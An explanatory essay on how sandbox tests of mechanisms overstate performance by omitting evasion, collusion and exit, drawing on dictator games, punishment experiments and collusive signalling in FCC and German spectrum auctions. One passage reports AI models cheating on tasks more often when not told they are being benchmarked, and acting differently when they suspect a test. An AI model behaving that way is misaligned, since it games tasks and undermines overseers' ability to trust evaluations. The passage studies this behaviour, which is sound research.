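# How Leaving Out Evasion, Collusion and Exit Makes Tests of AI Mechanisms Look Too Good

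## What a sandbox test measures and what it can leave out

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's actions into outcomes. Its designer chooses the rules so that participants who pursue their own interests also serve the designer's goal. For instance, a pollution fine should make installing a filter cheaper than dumping. Economists developed the theory of mechanisms, and researchers and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence, where the participants may be the companies that build AI systems or the systems themselves.

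Designers often run a sandbox test before they put a mechanism into full use, and sometimes instead of doing so. A sandbox test is a trial in a bounded setting: a computer simulation, a laboratory game, a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) or a supervised pilot. Every such setting limits what participants can do. A student bidding in a laboratory auction, for example, cannot call the other bidders the night before to agree on bids. If the auction then raises a good price, that is partly because of its rules and may also be partly because the bidders could not collude. We cannot tell from the price alone how much each contributed.

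### Strategies, equilibrium and the restricted game

A participant's strategy space is the set of all courses of action open to them. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) defined a mechanism as the participants' strategy spaces together with an outcome function, which assigns a physical result to every combination of strategies. A mechanism becomes a game when it is combined with payoffs, which represent how much each participant likes each result.

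A best response is the strategy that pays a participant most, given what everyone else does. An equilibrium is a situation in which no participant gains by changing strategy alone. The formal condition appears in Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of methods for studying games by simulation. With slightly simpler symbols, a combination of strategies ŝ is an equilibrium if, for every participant i,

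uᵢ(ŝᵢ, ŝ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′, ŝ₋ᵢ) for every s′ in Sᵢ

Here uᵢ is the participant's payoff, Sᵢ is the participant's strategy space and ŝ₋ᵢ is what everyone else does. The condition must hold for every strategy in Sᵢ, but a tester can check only the strategies that somebody has put into the test. Wellman and colleagues note that covering all of them is generally infeasible, and they call the interaction with a reduced set of strategies a restricted game. An omitted strategy is one that exists in the world but is impossible in the sandbox. The full game is the same interaction with the omitted strategies put back.

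The survey also defines regret, the most that a participant could gain by switching to another strategy. Behaviour with zero regret in the restricted game can have large regret in the full game, because the full game offers more strategies to switch to. Large regret makes the sandbox result unstable, but it does not show whether the mechanism will do better or worse in the full game. The overstatement measures that change. It is the mechanism's performance in the restricted game minus its performance in the full game, on whatever measure the designer cares about. The overstatement can be negative, and a later section proves when it must be positive.

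Hurwicz had much the same gap in mind when he argued that equilibria enforce themselves only if players confine themselves to "legal" strategies, the ones the mechanism prescribes. He was attacking the claim that nobody needs to police an equilibrium, because no player gains by departing alone and players in a non-cooperative game cannot collude. People who are willing to cheat are playing what he called the "true game", which also contains illegal strategies, and in that game a player may well gain by departing. He counted enforcement as successful when illegal strategies in the true game are less attractive than legal ones.

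Evasion means breaking a rule, or defeating its purpose, while avoiding detection or penalty, as when a shopkeeper keeps a second set of books for the tax office. Collusion means coordination among participants, by agreement or tacitly, that benefits them but undermines the mechanism's goal. For example, two builders might agree which of them will submit the low bid to build a school. Exit means leaving the mechanism, declining to join it, or moving to another one, as when a landlord sells a flat because of a rent cap.

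The equilibrium condition considers only one participant changing course at a time, so it can cover the shopkeeper's evasion but not collusion among the builders, who have to act together. The landlord breaks no law by leaving, so exit isn't one of Hurwicz's illegal strategies, but a test can omit it just as easily.

### A firm and its inspector

Suppose a regulator wants firms to fit a filter that costs 4. Inspectors catch half of the firms that openly go without one and fine them 10, so open violation costs 5 on average. A firm that cares only about expected cost therefore complies. In a sandbox with these two choices, a hundred such firms would all fit the filter.

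Outside the sandbox the firm has three more options.

| What the firm does | Expected cost | Possible in the sandbox? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceals the violation | 1 for hiding it, plus a one-in-ten chance of the fine of 10: 2 | No |
| Bribes the inspector | 2.5 | No |
| Leaves the market | 3 | No |
| Complies | 4 | Yes |
| Violates openly | a one-in-two chance of the fine of 10: 5 | Yes |

Concealment is now the best response. Compliance drops from 100% to zero, so the test overstated it by 100 percentage points, and the regret of a firm that still complies rises from 0 to 2. The filter, the fine and the inspectors' success against open violators are the same as in the test.

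The regulator now fixes the problems one at a time. Better sensors raise the chance of catching a hidden violation from one in ten to four in ten, which raises the cost of concealment to 5, so the firm switches to bribery, which costs 2.5. The regulator then rotates its inspectors so that none of them gets too close to the firm. This raises the price of a safe bribe to 6, so the firm leaves the market at a cost of 3. Enforcement is now successful in Hurwicz's sense, since every illegal option costs more than a legal one, but there is still no filter. Compliance becomes the cheapest choice again only when leaving also costs more than 4, perhaps because the regulator extends the rule to everything sold in the country, wherever the maker is based.

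The order of repairs can also mislead a tester. If the regulator had started by rotating inspectors to prevent bribes, nothing would have changed, because the firm was concealing anyway, and the tester might have concluded that rotation was useless. A subsidy that brought the cost of the filter below 2 would beat all three options at once, but a sandbox with two options gives the regulator no reason to pay for it.

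Real firms differ in their costs, so overstatements would usually be smaller than 100 points in practice. Prices would change too, since an inspector who knows that the fine has gone up will ask for more. The overstatement also depends on how the regulator measures success. A firm that shuts its plant counts as a failure if the regulator wants clean production, but as a success if the regulator only wants a clean river, in which case leaving exit out of the test doesn't overstate the result.

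### A laboratory game in which people could only give

In economics experiments with real money, leaving out an option has changed what people do. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much of it to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Usually more than 60% of dictators pass something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money. Many economists read this as evidence that people care about fairness towards strangers.

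List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, varied which actions the dictator could take. His subjects were undergraduates at the University of Maryland, and each played only one version. In the baseline, both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5 and could give any part of it to the other player in 50-cent steps. The second version also let the dictator take $1 from the other player. The third let the dictator take up to $5. The fourth had the same options as the third, but both players had first earned their money in a half-hour task that included sorting mail for a charity.

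| Version | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Could take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The students in the second row could still make every gift that the baseline students could make, yet the share of givers halved. A student who gives $1 because she likes the resulting split should still give $1 when she learns that she could also take $1. The firm's missing options mattered because the firm would pick them, but here the presence of a new option changed how people chose among the old ones.

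List offered an explanation that he called speculative. When people can only give, giving nothing is their meanest option, and an authority figure has just handed them money and asked whether they would like to share it. If they can also take money, giving nothing looks fairly decent. List did not conclude that people are simply selfish, because 66% of dictators neither gave nor took when both players had earned their money.

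A baseline of twenty-four dictators is small, but other studies have also found the effect. Bardsley's experiment, which predates List's and is reported in *Dictator game giving* (2008), found that a taking option could reverse subjects' generosity. In *Give and Take in Dictator Games* (2012), Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues ran the game over the internet with 881 Danish adults, and the share of givers fell from 74% to 34% when dictators could also take money. They suspected at first that the option to take might signal that the dictator owned all the money, so they added versions in which both players earned equal sums. The share still fell, from 71% to 36%. In *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed an earlier literature survey and found a significant effect where the survey had reported none. The size of the effect is less certain,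 since with comparable options 10% of List's students gave something, compared with 34% of the Danes.

Adding a taking option is different from describing the same decision as taking. In *Taking games*, Flage (2025) pooled 39 experiments in which dictators took from the recipient instead of giving, and found that this framing made dictators more generous.

In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) tested exit by asking 40 dictators to split $10, then offering each of them $9 to leave the game. If a dictator left, the other player would get nothing and never hear of the game. Eleven accepted, which is odd for anyone who cares only about how much each player ends up with, because a selfish player could have kept $10 and a kind one could have kept $9 and given $1. In a second study, the other player would not have learned of the game even if the dictator stayed, and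 only one dictator left. So some of the giving in the ordinary game, which has no exit option, seems to come from people who would have paid to avoid being asked.

In *Dictator giving when recipients can opt out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) let the recipient exit. When recipients were passive, adding an option to take money cut the share of dictators who gave from 64% to 42%. When recipients had chosen to enter, the same option cut it from 50% to 43%. This is weak evidence, because each version had fewer than forty dictators and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. But it suggests that the effect of leaving out one option can depend on whether another is left out too.

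Levitt and List (2007) made a broader argument from findings like these in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*. The researcher sets the rules and permitted actions in an experiment, whereas outside it the choice set is "almost limitless" and people build their own institutions. For example, passers-by can cross the road to avoid a panhandler, and panhandlers get less where crossing is easy. The laboratory also tends to give people one way to act on a motive when they would have several outside. Someone who gives money in a dictator game might volunteer time instead in ordinary life.

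Economists still disagree about how far laboratory results carry over to the field. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, a reply to Colin Camerer, Al-Ubaydli and List concluded that strong empirical claims must wait for more field experiments that bridge the two settings.

### Two faults that are easy to confuse with a missing strategy

A test can also mislead because participants know that it is a test, or because its conditions are unlike those of real use. Levitt and List's model of choice helps to keep these apart. It writes a person's utility as

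U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

where W is the value of the money and M is the moral cost or benefit. The letter a stands for the action, v for the stakes, n for the social norms against the action and s for how closely others are watching. Leaving out a strategy shortens the list of possible a's. Awareness of a test works through s. Unrepresentative conditions mean the wrong v, or the wrong people. (List's experiment suggests that the categories leak a little, since a shorter list of actions seems to shift the norm n as well.)

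If the firm fits the filter during a pilot because the ministry is watching, the fault lies in the firm's awareness of the test. If the pilot has recruited only firms whose filters cost 1, the fault lies in the sample, because those firms would comply even in the full game, where concealment costs 2. A pilot could correct both faults by using a hundred typical firms that believe it is real, but they still could not bribe the inspector, because the test simulates the inspector with a line of code.

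Awareness of being observed or tested can change behavior a lot even when the options stay the same. In one dictator experiment that Levitt and List describe, 46% of subjects gave at least $3 out of $10 under ordinary conditions, but 16% did so when the experimenter could not trace their choices. AI models can show the same sensitivity. peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and reported the findings as tentative in a forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when one added line described the environment as part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

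*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous robot-control tasks, reports a compatible result. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is weaker evidence because suspicion was not randomly assigned.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted performance substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that a model might do worse when it detects a test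 because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

A test can be informative even if the model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by an artificial-looking environment. If a model will meet the same strange task in real use, it will be suspicious there too, so the test still represents its behaviour reasonably well.

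An experiment's stakes and length can make it unrepresentative. Levitt and List cite a dictator experiment in which raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% of the money to 20%. They also cite a study of a real job in which workers who received a "gift" from their employer worked harder than others for the first few hours but no harder afterwards, so an experiment lasting one afternoon would have shown only the increase in effort.

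The faults can occur together, and their combined effect is hard to guess. List suspected that with full anonymity and suitable wording, nearly all of his dictators would have taken the whole $5. In the Danish experiment, dictators could take everything the other player had, and neither that player nor the experimenter knew who they were, but a third of them still gave something away.

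## Punishing free riders when they can punish back

In a dictator game one person makes one decision, so there is no enforcement scheme that could fail. Economists who study enforcement often use the public goods game instead. In this game everyone is better off if all contribute, but each person does better still by leaving others to contribute, which economists call free riding. A country free rides, for example, when it lets its neighbours cut greenhouse gas emissions without cutting its own. One possible remedy is to let group members fine each other. This worked remarkably well in early experiments, but the people who were fined had no good way to retaliate.

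### Why contributing nothing pays

In the usual version, four players each receive 20 units of experimental money. Each player decides how many units to put into a common project, without seeing what the others choose, and keeps the rest. Every unit in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four players, including those who put nothing in. If gᵢ is player i's contribution, player i earns

πᵢ = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4 (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

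A player loses 0.6 on each unit she contributes, because she gives up 1 and gets back 0.4. Contributing nothing is therefore her best choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. But each unit returns 1.6 to the group, a net gain of 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each earns 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each.

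People are more generous than this at first, but it doesn't last. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 such experiments. Players contributed an average of 40% to 60% of their money in the first periods, but 73% of them contributed nothing in the final period.

### Fines without a reply

Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would pay to punish free riders. At the University of Zurich, 112 students played ten periods of the ordinary game and ten periods of a version with a second stage, in which players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point cut the target's earnings for that period by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 unit, and ten points cost 30.

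Someone who cares only about money would never buy a punishment point in the last period, because it costs money and earns nothing. If everyone is like this and knows it, nobody expects to be punished in that period, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Contributions should then be zero in both versions.

Punishment raised contributions sharply. Among "strangers", whom the computer shuffled into new groups every period, the average contribution rose from 3.7 units to 11.5. Among "partners", who stayed in the same group, it rose from 7.5 to 17.0. In the last period with punishment, 82.5% of the partners contributed all 20 units, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last period without it.

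The students mostly aimed their points at free riders. Partners who contributed at least 14 units less than the average of their group mates received 6.8 points on average, which cost them about two-thirds of their earnings. People who received points seemed to understand why. Strangers who had contributed less than 20 units and received points raised their next contribution in 78% of cases, and partners did so in 89%. In their earlier working paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put the initial loss of earnings at roughly 40% compared with the game without punishment. By the final period, though, earnings were about 10% higher among strangers and 20% higher among partners.

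The computer told players how many points they had received in total, but not who had sent them. It also changed the order in which it listed the group's contributions, so nobody could follow one person from period to period. A player who resented losing money therefore couldn't tell whom to punish. Some may have retaliated anyway. Answers to a questionnaire suggested "blind revenge" as a possible motive, in which people who had received points punished high contributors in the next period because they guessed that high contributors had sent them.

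Fehr and Gächter chose this design because they wanted to know whether people punish even when it cannot benefit them, which required stopping anyone from building a reputation. Their experiment answers that question well. But the missing option to punish back matters when the question is whether a group can govern itself by fines.

### Adding a retaliation stage

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) kept the first two stages and added a third. Players learned how many points each of the others had sent them, and could buy "counter-points" against anyone who had sent them some. A counter-point did the same damage as a point. The price depended on the total sent to the same person over both stages, so a player who sent somebody 2 points and then 2 counter-points paid 6 units in all, the price of 4 points. The period ended after the third stage.

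The third stage seems to have changed real players' behavior a lot, though it should change nothing for players who care only about money, because retaliating costs money just as punishing does. The table gives average contributions, including those from two control sessions in which Nikiforakis repeated the one-way version.

| | All periods, no punishment | All periods, with punishment | Last period, no punishment | Last period, with punishment |
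|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, one-way (Fehr and Gächter) | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Strangers, one-way (Nikiforakis) | 6.9 | 10.4 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Strangers, retaliation possible (Nikiforakis) | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Partners, one-way (Fehr and Gächter) | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Partners, one-way (Nikiforakis) | 6.4 | 14.8 | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| Partners, retaliation possible (Nikiforakis) | 3.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

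One of these numbers needs explaining. Nikiforakis reported that contributions among strangers rose by only 5% when both punishment and retaliation were possible, from 3.59 to 3.77. But his three sessions averaged 6.80, 2.47 and 5.83, and the mean of those is 5.03. The figure of 3.77 is their sum divided by four. The real rise was about 40%, which is not so far from the 51% in his one-way control. (The partners' last-period average of 3.2 corrects a similar slip. He gives it as 2.71.)

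Correcting for the groups' different starting points weakens the result for strangers but doesn't remove it. A simple subtraction gives an overstatement of 5.4 units, which is too high because the people in the control session were more generous to start with. Compared with each group's own contributions without punishment, one-way punishment added 3.5 units and punishment with retaliation added 1.4. The gap was much wider in the last period, at 6.4 units against 1.3. Contributions held up in the control session but gradually fell when players could retaliate.

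The samples are very small. Each session had twelve people, and since strangers keep mixing within a session, a session is close to a single observation. The test among strangers therefore compares three sessions with one. In one of the three, four people never contributed anything, and contributions were lower with punishment than without it. The evidence from partners is somewhat better, because all six groups contributed more with punishment and retaliation than without either. But the gain was only 4.8 units, compared with 8.4 in the one-way control.

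Nikiforakis reached the same main conclusion in the published article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008). Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

### Few people have to retaliate

In the 2004 sessions, players retaliated against only about a quarter of the punishments among strangers and 30% of those among partners, but the possibility of retaliation alone seems to have done much to weaken punishment. Nikiforakis's players punished less often than the students in Zurich, although they had more free riding to punish. Punishment also lost much of its effect. Only 29% of strangers and 30% of partners raised their contributions after being punished. One player spent 77 points punishing the other members of his group without getting them to cooperate, and by the end he had cut his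 own contribution too.

So an omitted strategy can matter a great deal even if people seldom use it when they can. A tester who restored the option to retaliate but only counted how often people used it would probably underestimate its importance.

*Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) examines why people retaliate. At the University of York, 336 students played a public goods game for 15 periods, either as individuals or in teams of three. Each team chatted for a minute before every decision, and the computer then used the median of the three members' choices. Contributions were modestly higher when players could punish and retaliate than when they could do neither, but the difference was not statistically significant for individuals or for teams.

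Players who had punished a low contributor suffered about as much retaliation as players who had punished a generous one. The reason may have been that retaliation was emotional. Two coders sorted the teams' chat messages by motive, and only an emotional motive reliably predicted retaliation. Nikiforakis had attributed retaliation to a mixture of strategy and a desire for revenge.

Measuring regret in money would not reveal that a test leaves out the option to retaliate in the last period. Retaliating then loses the player money, so a player without the option has no monetary regret about lacking it. By contrast, the firm with the filter concealed its violation because concealment was cheaper, which anyone who listed the firm's costs could have predicted.

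Kamei and Tabero's results fit Nikiforakis's, but they can't show how much of the disappointing outcome was due to retaliation. Kamei and Tabero ran no sessions with one-way punishment, so their students might have responded weakly to that too.

### Contributions hold up but earnings do not

Nikiforakis's third stage left out some options too. For example, nobody could punish a person for failing to punish, or defend a punisher who had suffered retaliation. Nikiforakis thought that punishing people who didn't punish free riders might raise cooperation. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) removed most of these limits.

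They also made the game longer. Gächter, Renner and Sefton had shown in 2008 that the gains from one-way punishment can exceed its cost over 50 periods, as groups learn to cooperate and have less need to punish. Engelmann and Nikiforakis tested whether this would still happen if people could punish back. They had 120 students at the University of Melbourne play for 30 periods in fixed groups of four, with ten groups in each of three treatments. The first had no punishment. The second, "standard" punishment, had one punishment stage per period and gave players new identification numbers each time, so that nobody could take revenge in a later period. In the third, "rich" punishment, players kept their numbers throughout and saw who had punished whom. A new punishment stage followed whenever somebody had punished in the previous one, until everyone stopped or ran out of money. In both treatments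 with punishment, each punishment point cost the punisher 1 unit and the target 3.

| | Contribution, all periods | Contribution, periods 16–30 | Points sent per player, periods 16–30 | Earnings, periods 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.17 | 4.45 | none | 22.67 |
| Standard punishment | 13.54 | 14.76 | 0.29 | 27.69 |
| Rich punishment | 12.63 | 12.53 | 0.80 | 24.34 |

Leaving out retaliation hardly changed contributions. The standard version overstated the average contribution by 0.91 units over the whole game, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who judged punishment by contributions alone would conclude that the simpler test was good enough.

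The results for earnings were different. In the second half, standard punishment raised earnings by a statistically significant 5.0 units per period over no punishment. Rich punishment raised them by 1.7 units, about two-thirds less, and that increase was not statistically significant.

We can see where it went by rewriting the payoff formula for the average player. If all four players contribute one more unit, each of them ends up 0.6 better off. If all four send one more point, average earnings fall by 4 (1 to pay for the point and 3 in damage), so

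average earnings = 20 + 0.6c − 4p

where c is the average contribution and p is the average number of points that a player sends. Under standard punishment in the second half this gives 20 + 8.9 − 1.2 = 27.7, and under rich punishment 20 + 7.5 − 3.2 = 24.3. Lower contributions account for about 1.3 units of the difference and extra punishment for about 2. With standard punishment, players sent far fewer points as the game went on. With rich punishment they kept sending them, and many of those points went to settle scores.

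Still, each treatment had only ten groups, and the difference in second-half earnings between standard and rich punishment was not significant (p = 0.33), so the true loss from retaliation could be much smaller than the measured 3.35 units, or larger. Most of the heavy punishment came from two groups that fell into long feuds, so retaliation looks more like a risk of large losses for a few groups than a steady loss for all of them. Only the rich treatment let players keep their identities, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of the different number of stages.

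The length of the game also mattered. In the first 15 periods, average earnings were almost identical in the three treatments, at 23.53, 23.55 and 23.45. (Engelmann and Nikiforakis give an average of 23.00 for rich punishment over all 30 periods, which does not fit the 23.90 average of its two halves.) A test that stopped after 15 periods would have missed the benefit of one-way punishment, and therefore the earnings lost to retaliation.

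Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that results like these may help explain why groups so often give the power to punish to a few people, such as the police or the head of a department. Designers who let language-model agents punish one another face the same choice, and if they tested only standard punishment, they would see little reason to limit that power to a few agents.

### When players can explain themselves

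*Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence against the importance of retaliation. In the experiment, 192 students at the University of Valencia played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, keeping the same identification numbers throughout. The first and last ten rounds were the ordinary game. In the middle ten, all groups could punish and retaliate, and some could also send messages.

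In one version, players at the punishment stage could tell others how much "one should contribute" and choose one of three reasons. In another, anybody who retaliated had to write something to the target. A third version had both kinds of message. Andrighetto and colleagues also compared their results with sessions that they had run earlier in the same laboratory, with punishment but no retaliation stage. These were the average contributions in the middle ten rounds:

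| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment only | 10.65 | 14.46 |
| Punishment and retaliation | 10.03 | 14.05 to 15.42, depending on the kind of message |

Adding the retaliation stage did not significantly change contributions in either column, but where retaliation was possible, adding messages raised contributions by at least 40%. Without messages, players earned 21.43 units per round with punishment only and 22.64 when they could also retaliate, and this difference was not significant either. With messages, they earned 28.03 with punishment only and about 26 when they could also retaliate, so the option to retaliate may still have reduced earnings.

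Andrighetto and colleagues think their results likely differ from Nikiforakis's because they used fixed identification numbers. Players knew who had punished them, so even in the sessions without a retaliation stage they could take revenge in the next round. Punishment in those sessions was therefore less one-way than in Zurich, where the computer hid the punisher's identity. Punishment without messages also did little to raise contributions in Valencia, so there was little gain for retaliation to undo.

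The link between fear of retaliation and free riding may also be weaker than Nikiforakis's results suggest. Andrighetto and colleagues describe a three-player game by Balafoutas and colleagues (2014) in which one player could take money from another and a third could punish the taker. When the taker could retaliate, the third player was much less willing to punish, but takers behaved no more selfishly.

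Most punishment experiments leave out the option of talking. In Valencia, punishment looked worse without it than when people could explain themselves. More than 70% of the messages at the punishment stage argued that everyone would be better off. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest that such messages made punishment look like the enforcement of a shared rule, so people were less inclined to take it personally.

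## Spectrum auctions: laboratory trials and bidders who signalled through their bids

Unlike the experimenters in Valencia, who gave students a way to send messages and argue about contributions, the US telecommunications regulator forbids rival bidders in its auctions to discuss their strategies. In 1996 and 1997, some bidders apparently threatened each other anyway, through their bids. Economists had tested the auction's format in a laboratory before its first use. There is good evidence of the signalling but much less evidence that the laboratory trials were at fault, even though the episode looks like a clear case of a sandbox that left out collusion.

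### The auction and its trials at Caltech

In August 1993 President Clinton signed a law that let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auction licences to use the radio spectrum. The FCC had a year to begin, as McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie recount, and it chose a new format, the simultaneous ascending auction. Many licences go on sale at once, and in each round a firm can bid on several, raising the highest bid on each by at least a set increment, often 10%. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes without a new bid on any of them, and then each licence goes to its highest bidder. A firm that finds the Chicago licence too expensive can therefore switch to Milwaukee while both are still for sale.

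After each round the FCC published every bid and the name of the firm that made it. *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions* (Banks, Olson and colleagues) traces this choice to a belief that a licence is worth roughly the same to every bidder, but that each bidder knows only part of what determines its value. If AT&T bids high, other firms learn that the licence is probably valuable and bid more themselves. *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (Marshall and Marx) points out that this argument for publishing so much assumes nobody is colluding. Colluding firms can use the same information to check whether their partners are keeping to the deal.

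Auction theory could not settle every detail of the new design, so economists at Caltech, led by Charles Plott, turned to experiments. *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott 1997) describes how they tested broad rules while the FCC was still deciding on them, helped to develop the bidding software, and later used that experience to help run the first auctions. Their first client may have been the telephone company Pacific Bell rather than the FCC. According to Knowt's *Guala 2001*, a set of student notes, Pacific Bell hired the team in 1993, and the experiments initially helped to choose between an ascending auction and one that accepts bids for packages of licences.

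The notes also describe the experiments as a way to check whether goods go to the people who value them most, which economists call efficiency. A laboratory can measure this exactly, because the experimenter decides what each item is worth to each subject. It was a sensible thing to measure, since efficiency was also the FCC's stated primary objective. But collusion can leave efficiency untouched, as an example from Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, makes clear. Two people bid for two items:

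| | Value of item A | Value of item B |
|---|---|---|
| First bidder | 38 | 8 |
| Second bidder | 36 | 29 |

If the bidders compete, the first wins A for 36 and the second wins B for 8, so the seller collects 44. If they collude, they both start by bidding on A. When its price reaches 8, the second bidder can bid 9 and make a profit of at most 27, or buy B at the minimum price of 1 and make 28. She switches to B, and both stop bidding. The first bidder could try for B as well, but she would return to A and push its price up to 36, which would cut his profit from 30 to 2. Each item goes to the same person as before, so efficiency is still 100%, but the seller collects only 9.

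People can learn to collude in a laboratory without talking. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk sold two items at a time to fixed groups of students, up to 25 times in a row, and called a group collusive if its average price was less than half the competitive prediction. When the two items together were worth the sum of their separate values, 3 of 30 pairs of newcomers colluded, compared with 10 of 18 pairs who had taken part in an earlier session. No group of five did. A trial with newcomers could therefore allow every move that collusion requires and still produce very little collusion.

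Plott does not mention collusion in his summary of the Caltech programme, so the summary does not show whether his subjects could collude or whether any tried.

### Threats in the last three digits

Between August 1996 and January 1997, the FCC sold 1,479 licences in the DEF auction, named after the three frequency blocks on offer in each of 493 markets. The FCC reserved the F licences for smaller companies. The auction had 153 registered bidders and lasted 275 rounds, but competition was light given the number of licences.

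Bids often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so the last three digits hardly affected what a firm paid. In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) found that some bidders used these digits to name a market. Two telephone companies, USWest and McLeod, were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. In round 59 USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 since round 24. McLeod had to pay an extra $58,000 to take Waterloo back, and it bid for Rochester once more. In round 64 USWest bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another Iowa licence that McLeod had seemed sure to get, and raised its bid for Rochester to $1,059,000. McLeod took Marshalltown back too, but never bid for Rochester again.

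USWest's threats cost it nothing, because McLeod outbid it on both Iowa licences (Klemperer 2002, *What Really Matters in Auction Design*), whereas participants in the public goods experiments had to pay to punish others.

A bidder could make the same threat without the digits. NorthCoast and NextWave were bidding against each other for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, a licence NextWave had held for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back at a higher price and gave up Canton. AT&T used a coded bid early in the auction and then stopped adding market numbers to its threats. Cramton and Schwartz suspect it had a lot to lose if it attracted the FCC's attention. The FCC later fined another bidder, Mercury, $650,000 over its trailing digits.

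Marshall and Marx write that the FCC's designers were not focused on deterring collusion and did not anticipate a problem with the last three digits of large bids. In a model without collusion, those digits have no strategic value.

### What the threats were worth

To find out how common this was, Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids for likely retaliation. It picked out bids in markets where the bidder had shown no recent interest, made against a firm that had just outbid it for a licence it wanted. They then checked these bids by hand and discarded ambiguous ones, including some threats that may have worked so fast that they looked like coincidence. This left 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 of which used coded digits. In 19 of the 37, the threatening firm won the licence it was after within five rounds. These judgments rest on circumstantial evidence, and Cramton and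 Schwartz make no claim about what any company intended.

They estimated the cost to the government in two ways, with very different results. First, they used markets without signalling to predict what each licence should have sold for, and compared these predictions with the prices of the licences that firms won by threats. The shortfall was $12 million to $18 million, less than 1% of the $2 billion the auction raised. Threats also pushed up the prices of the licences that firms used for punishment, by about $5.5 million in total.

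The second method compared bidders instead of markets. Only six firms signalled regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. The table shows what they paid per person covered, first as a simple average and then adjusted for differences between markets, such as population growth and the number of early bidders.

| | Six signalling firms | Other bidders |
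|---|---|---|
| D and E licences, average | $2.52 | $4.34 |
| D and E licences, adjusted | $3.06 | $4.41 |
| F licences, average | $1.67 | $1.65 |
| F licences, adjusted | $1.23 | $1.47 |

After adjustment, the signalling firms paid 31% less for D and E licences. Cramton and Schwartz give 36% because they divide the difference by the midpoint of the two prices. The adjustment for these licences also allows for Sprint, which did not signal and paid far more than anyone else.

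Cramton and Schwartz think the first method misses most of the effect. Firms made threats where a rival was already driving up the price, so the markets with visible threats were unusually competitive. Elsewhere the possibility of a threat may have kept rivals away, much as the fear of a price war can keep prices high in an industry where price wars are rare. The possibility of retaliation seemed to work the same way in Nikiforakis's experiment.

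Still, the six firms may have paid less for another reason, such as being better at finding licences that nobody else wanted. A comparison between bidders cannot rule this out. Cramton and Schwartz say only that an indirect loss of revenue is likely.

### An opening bid as an offer

In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of spectrum in the same kind of auction, and every new bid had to beat the previous one by at least 10%. Klemperer describes how two companies divided the blocks between them. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. The only other credible bidder, T-Mobil, bid less. Since 18.18 plus 10% is almost 20, T-Mobil could take the first five blocks at the price Mannesmann was bidding for the other five. It did so and left blocks 6 to 10 alone. The auction closed after two rounds, with each company holding half of the spectrum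 at the same low price.

One of T-Mobil's managers said there had been no agreement with Mannesmann, but T-Mobil had understood the first bid as an offer. According to Klemperer, T-Mobil also understood the threat behind the offer, which was that Mannesmann would bid up the price of the other half if T-Mobil kept bidding on Mannesmann's half.

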